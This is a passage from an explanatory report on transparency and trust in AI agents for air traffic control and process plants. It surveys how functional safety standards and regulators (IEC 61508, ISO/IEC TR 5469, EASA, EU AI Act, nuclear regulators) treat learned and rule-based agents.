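The planning grade shows a difficulty with giving agents an examination written for people. According to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), Hawk does not plan beyond its next instruction, and controllers can only infer from its past instructions whether it behaves as if it had a plan. If a trainee moves an aircraft early, an instructor can reasonably conclude that the trainee has thought ahead and would do so in other traffic. Hawk makes the same move because a rule about moving aircraft early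 applies, so the move is just as useful in that exercise but is weaker evidence of what Hawk will do when no rule fits.

Safety was the only competency that stayed unsatisfactory, and it may also be the hardest to write as rules. An exit level is a single condition to check, but to ensure separation, an agent has to consider what could happen if pilots respond late, the wind changes or the radio fails, and whether avoiding one aircraft creates a conflict with another.

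Kent and colleagues are trying to solve this with Mallard, a newer rule-based agent that simulates every proposed solution before accepting it. Mallard works as follows:

1. Predict the movements of all aircraft for up to an hour, including cases with different winds, late pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact.
2. Take the earliest conflict and try standard solutions in a fixed order, such as moving both aircraft sideways or sending one of them lower.
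3. Simulate the whole sector again. If the change has caused another conflict, solve that one too, up to a total of three changes.
4. If this doesn't work, undo the last change and try the next solution on the list.
5. Accept the first plan that keeps every aircraft safe. If there is none, send the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alert a controller.

Each change Mallard makes comes from a named solution to a particular conflict, so controllers can follow its reasoning. To achieve this, its designers accepted a narrower scope. Mallard works only where aircraft follow fixed lanes, and it hands over to people when severe weather closes them. UK controllers who walked through its logic found it broadly familiar. When Kent and colleagues described Mallard, it had resolved conflicts in a few of the practice exercises but had not yet taken the full examination.

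### Showing controllers the reasons

Procter's team asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon control simulated traffic. When a controller selected an aircraft, the screen highlighted the other aircraft that restricted what it could do. For Falcon, the screen also showed the planned paths. Both displays listed the agent's recent instructions.

The controllers found Hawk easier to interpret. One said that Falcon's display showed both the relevant aircraft and Falcon's plans for all the other flights, and that this was "a lot to interpret". Part of the difference may be due to the display, because Hawk had no such plans to display. Falcon's reasoning is also more complicated. It starts with the aircraft that affect a new arrival, adds the aircraft that affect those, and plans for the whole group together. A turn may therefore depend on an aircraft that seems unrelated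 to it.

The displays helped controllers find specific faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would gain one nautical mile every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. A developer could act on this by changing one threshold. In another case, despite Hawk's simplicity, the controllers could not understand why it kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation, which they called over-controlling.

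Better understanding may have lowered the controllers' trust. One said that when an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative". The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe yet not trusted. This differs from MAHALO's idea that controllers want advice resembling their own, because these controllers applied a standard shared across their profession. If the agents did control badly, the lower trust was well calibrated, and a researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly counted it against the displays.

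The study can't establish how much the displays changed the controllers' trust. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary, don't say how many controllers took part, and describe no comparison without the displays. They also don't say whether the controllers saw the original or the revised Hawk. The controllers were watching a simulation and had no traffic of their own to handle, so they had time to discuss the agents' reasons.

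Other interviews from the project also suggest that controllers want reasons at first but base their trust on performance. In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), a professor who works on Bluebird quotes a controller interested in an agent that made suggestions, "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". Another recalled that controllers had been nervous about a new automatic conflict alert but soon came to trust it because its predictions were nearly always right.

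### Rules and learned agents before the same judges

Bluebird could provide the missing comparison between rules and a learned agent, because any agent that can send instructions to the simulator can take its examination. Pepper and colleagues write that the project has developed five mature agents, at least one of them with reinforcement learning, but they report examination results only for the rule-based and optimising ones. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on a website for assurance cases, describes a learned agent with two layers of 64 units, similar in size to the network on the distillation tower. This agent passes the examination only in an imagined near-future trial, for which the case study gives no grades. The case study also raises the question of whether the agent should take the examination at all.

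Kent and colleagues describe how agents trained by trial and error often make a stream of tiny changes to heading or speed. A simulated aircraft can follow these easily, but a controller would have to read each one out and hear the pilot repeat it, so the agent could lose marks for controlling. Developers can reduce the problem by combining small changes into a single instruction. They also object that such agents are hard to verify, but Kent and colleagues are promoting a rule-based alternative, so an examination would be a fairer test than their opinion.

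Experts have also compared learned agents with alternatives other than rule-based agents. In MAHALO, air traffic controllers judged advice from a reinforcement-learning program against advice modelled on controllers' own solutions. In *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experts judged that a learned controller recovered a simulated jet trainer from dangerous positions better than classical control methods did. These experts worked for Turkish Aerospace, whose aircraft the project concerned.

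A fair comparison would give a rule-based and a learned agent the same new exercises, with instructors who didn't know which agent they were watching. Both development teams would also have the same time to respond to the reports before a second attempt. Bluebird's next planned step, according to the magazine Aerospace America, is instead a 2026 experiment that would feed live traffic data to the project's best agent and compare it with human controllers. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes the aim as a live shadow trial of one sector.

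## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

Before a learned agent can move a valve or turn an aircraft, people other than its developers have to accept the case that it is safe. In a chemical plant, the company's managers and a functional safety assessor usually decide, while a regulator decides in aviation and nuclear power. Most of the standards and guidance they use either predate today's learned agents or are still drafts. For now, an engineer has the best chance of approval if fixed, readable logic performs the safety function. The learned agent above that logic needs test results, explanations for its reviewers and a record of what it does.

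### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

Companies that develop safety products follow IEC 61508, and process plants that build safety systems from those products follow IEC 61511, according to slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2024).

Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate failure rates for random hardware faults. Software failures are systematic, so developers normally have to show how they specified, designed and checked the program instead. Part 3 of the 2010 edition grades the techniques they might use at each SIL. These are four of them:

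| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program on test cases | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Analysing the code without running it | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

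The last row concerns only programs that use AI to correct faults, for example by inferring what a failed sensor would have read. It does not mention a neural network that controls a valve, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI. Developers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they give reasons and the assessor agrees.

The general requirements are a bigger obstacle for a network. Developers have to trace each safety requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it. On the distillation tower, a requirement to close the steam valve below a certain level can be traced to one line of a rule, but not to any particular number among the network's 4,673. Test coverage is also less informative for a network. From SIL 3 upwards, the standard highly recommends tests that exercise every branch of the program. A set of rules needs a separate test for each outcome of each condition.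 The network does the same multiplications for every input and has practically no branches, so a single test would reach 100 per cent coverage and the assessor would learn almost nothing from it.

IEC 61511 lets plant engineers write safety logic in restricted languages such as ladder diagrams, which resemble relay circuits. Engineers who use a general-purpose language, as a neural network would require, must meet the software part of IEC 61508 instead. In practice, this favours short, readable rules for interlocks.

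An agent that only optimises the steam valve would belong to the ordinary control system and need no SIL. But in the plant's hazard analysis, analysts must not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for such a system unless it was built to the safety standard. A new learned agent would need to run for 34 years without a failure to demonstrate even that rate, so a cautious assessor would assume a worse one and ask for a better interlock.

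### Drafts on AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design or verify safety functions. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing methods apply. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify the requirements the system must satisfy and find other ways to show that it does. For class III, engineers cannot yet do this. A decision tree with a dozen leaves could plausibly be in class I, because an assessor can review and test it like any other program. The tower's network would more likely be in class II.

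The report also considers how closely the AI is connected to the safety function. If the agent controls the steam valve and a separate interlock protects the heater, the agent is outside the safety function but can still affect it by triggering the interlock more often. The assessor therefore has to know how often the agent will trigger the interlock, and a record of past operation is better evidence of that than an explanation of the agent's decisions.

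ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance part covers the same three uses of AI. The examples part was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, and ISO/IEC lists no later stage, so plant engineers cannot yet cite the series as an agreed standard.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is also being prepared. IEC (2025) put a draft of Part 4, on definitions, to a vote. CENELEC's entry for *prEN IEC 61508-5:2025* (2025), on choosing a SIL, gave 7 September 2026 as the publication date but still listed the text as unpublished. The 2010 table applies until a new Part 3 replaces it. An engineer starting a project now should agree with the assessor on which edition to use.

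### An assurance case for the steam valve

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), explains that UK authorities normally expect established technology to conform to standards, but accept arguments from first principles where no standard exists. The guide, whose contributors include former inspectors of nuclear and industrial safety, states that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely in all its functions, and that AI will need "alternative safety arguments".

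Engineers set out such an argument in an assurance case, which connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states what could still be wrong. Suppose the claim is that the agent will make the tower's heater run dry at most once in 300 years:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lets the level reach the interlock's limit at most three times a year | One year of supervised closed-loop operation in which it never did | The year had one winter and no serious feed failure |
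| The interlock fails at most once in 1,000 demands | Assessment to SIL 3 and regular tests | A technician may leave it bypassed after maintenance |
| Nothing disables the interlock at the moment the agent fails | Separate level sensors of different types and a separate shut-off valve | The same residue may foul both sensors |
| The agent in use is the one that was tested | Frozen parameters, and a new review for each update | The plant may change around the agent |

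The limit of three events a year is the 95 per cent upper bound after one year without an event. Multiplying it by one in 1,000 gives 0.003 accidents a year, or one in about 330 years. With a SIL 2 interlock, which may fail once in 100 demands, the same year of operation would support a claim of no more than one accident in 33 years.

The calculation is most sensitive to the third claim. If a shared cause disabled the interlock in one of every ten demands, the heater could run dry about once in three years. An assessor should therefore spend more time on the sensors than on the network. Explanations can still help with the first claim. If attributions show that the agent reacts to outdoor temperature, one winter of testing is weaker evidence than it seemed. The assessor may worry a little less about summer if they show nothing suspicious, but that doesn't change the figure of three a year.

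The IET's guide proposes ten "pillars" for such a case, including data, algorithmic behaviour, human factors and maintenance, and recommends considering them together. It sets no minimum standard for any of them, and warns that following the guide may not be enough to comply with the law.

### Aviation's explanations for different readers

Aviation has the most detailed proposals on explanation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It separates explanations that help people understand a model during development or after an event from those that users need while they work. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes the result as three types of explainability, for developers, for users, and for governance and maintenance after operation. For an agent that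 resolves conflicts between aircraft, the difference might look like this:

| Reader | What EASA expects the applicant to provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Documented methods for explaining the model or its individual outputs | Attributions show that a turn depended on an aircraft 80 miles away |
| Controller | Understandable, relevant and timely information on how the system reached its result | "This turn passes seven miles behind the crossing aircraft" |
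| Investigator | Records that reconstruct the inputs, the outputs and the exchanges with the user | The agent advised a turn at 14:02, and the controller rejected it at 14:03 |

Investigators depend mainly on good records. If a network has frozen weights and a recorder has stored its inputs, an investigator can rerun each decision and change one input at a time to find out what mattered, even if nobody could interpret the network beforehand. An agent built on a language model is harder to investigate because it may answer the same question differently on the second run. EASA asks for crashworthy storage for systems on board aircraft. It also points out that official safety investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish individual responsibility. That will only partly reassure operators who fear blame, because an employer or a court can hold its own inquiry.

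EASA also wants systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the conditions for which the developer guaranteed performance. Its guidance covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. On the tower, for example, a low level and a high feed rate may each be normal, but the agent may never have encountered them together, and checking each range separately would miss this. The agency also wants a measure of the system's confidence in each output, which a controller could use to decide when to look more closely.

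EASA's guidance on explaining models to developers is less definite. It names methods such as heat maps for image classifiers, but presents them as illustrations and expects better practices to emerge from research. An applicant has to choose and document a method, but EASA does not say how faithful its explanations must be to the model, or what to do when two methods disagree.

EASA says that an explanation should sometimes reduce the user's trust, for example when it warns of a malfunction. This fits the aim of calibrated trust better than the measure used in many experiments, which counted higher acceptance as success.

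### Europe's proposed rules

In November 2025, EASA turned part of this guidance into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal classifies systems by their authority, then adjusts the evidence to their effect on safety. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments from the consultation, which closed in March. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

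The formal proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A June 2026 draft (EASA, 2026) extends EASA's separate guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human user may not be present. The rules for agents trained by reinforcement learning are therefore at an earlier stage than those for an ordinary classifier.

A system with readable rules may still be treated as AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* counts expert systems and search and optimisation methods as AI. By that definition, both of the Project Bluebird agents examined would probably qualify, Hawk for its expert rules and Falcon for its search. But a developer could answer some of EASA's questions about Hawk by pointing to a rule.

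In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. For example, an engineer could use a learned program to propose rules for a controller, then prove the rules safe with a trusted model checker. The assessor could then concentrate on the proof. This approach would not work for an agent that sends a new instruction every few seconds, unless a monitor could verify each one.

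The same paper states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For the tower, this would mean asking whether the operator has time to check a recommendation while six alarms are sounding.

### A narrow standard for machine learning

Airborne software normally has to satisfy DO-178C, which, like IEC 61508, expects developers to trace code to requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a neural network breaks this traceability because its weights come from training, not from a requirements document. It also objects that a network may give different outputs for the same input, though a valve controller with frozen weights does not.

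The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on this gap since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that relies heavily on measured performance. Developers would define requirements for the whole system, control the quality of the training data and show that the model meets its performance thresholds. Once installed, the model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or neither.

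Three limits on the draft's scope matter for agents. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, so it excludes agents trained by trial and error. It also excludes models that keep learning after installation. Finally, it excludes functions that need a development assurance level stricter than C, on a scale from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Level C is for functions whose failure could noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Large-aircraft rules allow such failures at a rate of about one per 100,000 flight hours.

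The first ballot on the draft machine-learning standard drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the text as a draft. The committee aims to publish a report on what reinforcement learning would require in June 2027. The first issue of the standard excludes human factors, which will have their own report, so a developer could meet the standard without showing that pilots or controllers understand the system.

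### Nuclear power

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators set out a common approach in September 2024 in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They expect AI to develop faster than the nuclear standards for it, and advise companies to start from existing principles of safety engineering. How much caution is needed should depend on how serious a failure would be and how much the AI can do on its own. A program that moves control rods would need far more caution than one that sorts maintenance reports.

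This approach relies heavily on the design around the AI. The regulators recognise that engineers can't easily quantify how often an AI component will fail, so a company should design the plant to tolerate wrong outputs, for instance by keeping a separate protection system that the AI cannot influence. The paper also covers human factors, management of the AI over its lifetime and the content of a safety case. It states shared principles and does not replace any country's licensing rules.

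The US regulator then had its own guidance reviewed by the Southwest Research Institute in 2024. One group of gaps came from guides that assume a person performs the task. For example, a guide may require an operator to verify a reading without defining what counts as verification by software. Agents that give advice avoid most of these gaps because a person still performs the task.

### Guidance for plant control systems

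For other plants, the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is the most relevant official text on AI in control systems. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the particular use, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe failure. It recommends keeping people involved in decisions that matter for safety and making sure the plant can keep running without the AI.

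The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies behind it specialise in cybersecurity. An engineer who follows it will have useful evidence about network separation, suppliers and fallback to manual control, but no failure rate to meet. It also relies heavily on human oversight, although operators may not notice a wrong recommendation. The British chemical engineers at the IChemE roundtable wanted their government either to explore regulation or to help collect good practice as it emerged, and the agencies' guidance does some of that collecting.

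### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production is not on that list, but an agent in a chemical plant could still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of equipment that an outside body must approve, such as some pressure vessels. A steam-valve optimiser with a separate interlock may not be high-risk, but its owner would need legal advice, because a component whose failure endangers people can also count as a safety component.

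Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. The article does not prescribe attributions, readable models or any other method. For a valve agent, a statement of which feed rates the developers tested might be more useful than a chart of Shapley values.

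Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent this bias. Simulator trials in which operators rejected wrong recommendations would give a supplier better evidence of effective oversight.

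The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aviation follows a separate route, in which EASA writes the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

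The Act may be more lenient than EASA on hand-written rules. Its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out operations according to rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to the tower's three rules. It could still cover an expert system that draws its own inferences from stored knowledge.

### Explanation as an end or a means

Standards and regulators would differ on how to treat a network that had controlled a tower for 40 years without a dangerous failure but that nobody could explain. IEC 61508 allows software to qualify on its record in use, provided that the version and conditions match those in the record and the owner has recorded every failure. Forty years would support a dangerous failure rate just inside SIL 1, so an assessor could in principle accept the network for a function at that level without an explanation. The SAE and EUROCAE draft also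 relies mainly on performance, but it would exclude the network if it had been trained by trial and error. The nuclear regulators would focus on whatever protects the tower when the network is wrong.

EASA comes closest to requiring explanation for its own sake, because its guidance sets explainability objectives that still apply when a system performs well. But its stated reasons are practical. It expects users to lose track of the system's logic as automation takes over more of the work, which could make cooperation less efficient and damage trust. The AI Act likewise connects transparency to proper use and oversight. It gives some people affected by an AI decision a right to an explanation, but not for the systems it lists under critical infrastructure.

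If explanation is a means to an end, an engineer should be able to show that it works, and the results of experiments on operators so far give a regulator reason to ask for that evidence. The applicant could report how many planted faults the reviewers found and how many wrong recommendations the operators rejected. None of these texts sets a pass threshold for either test, so the applicant and the assessor would have to agree on one before the trial.
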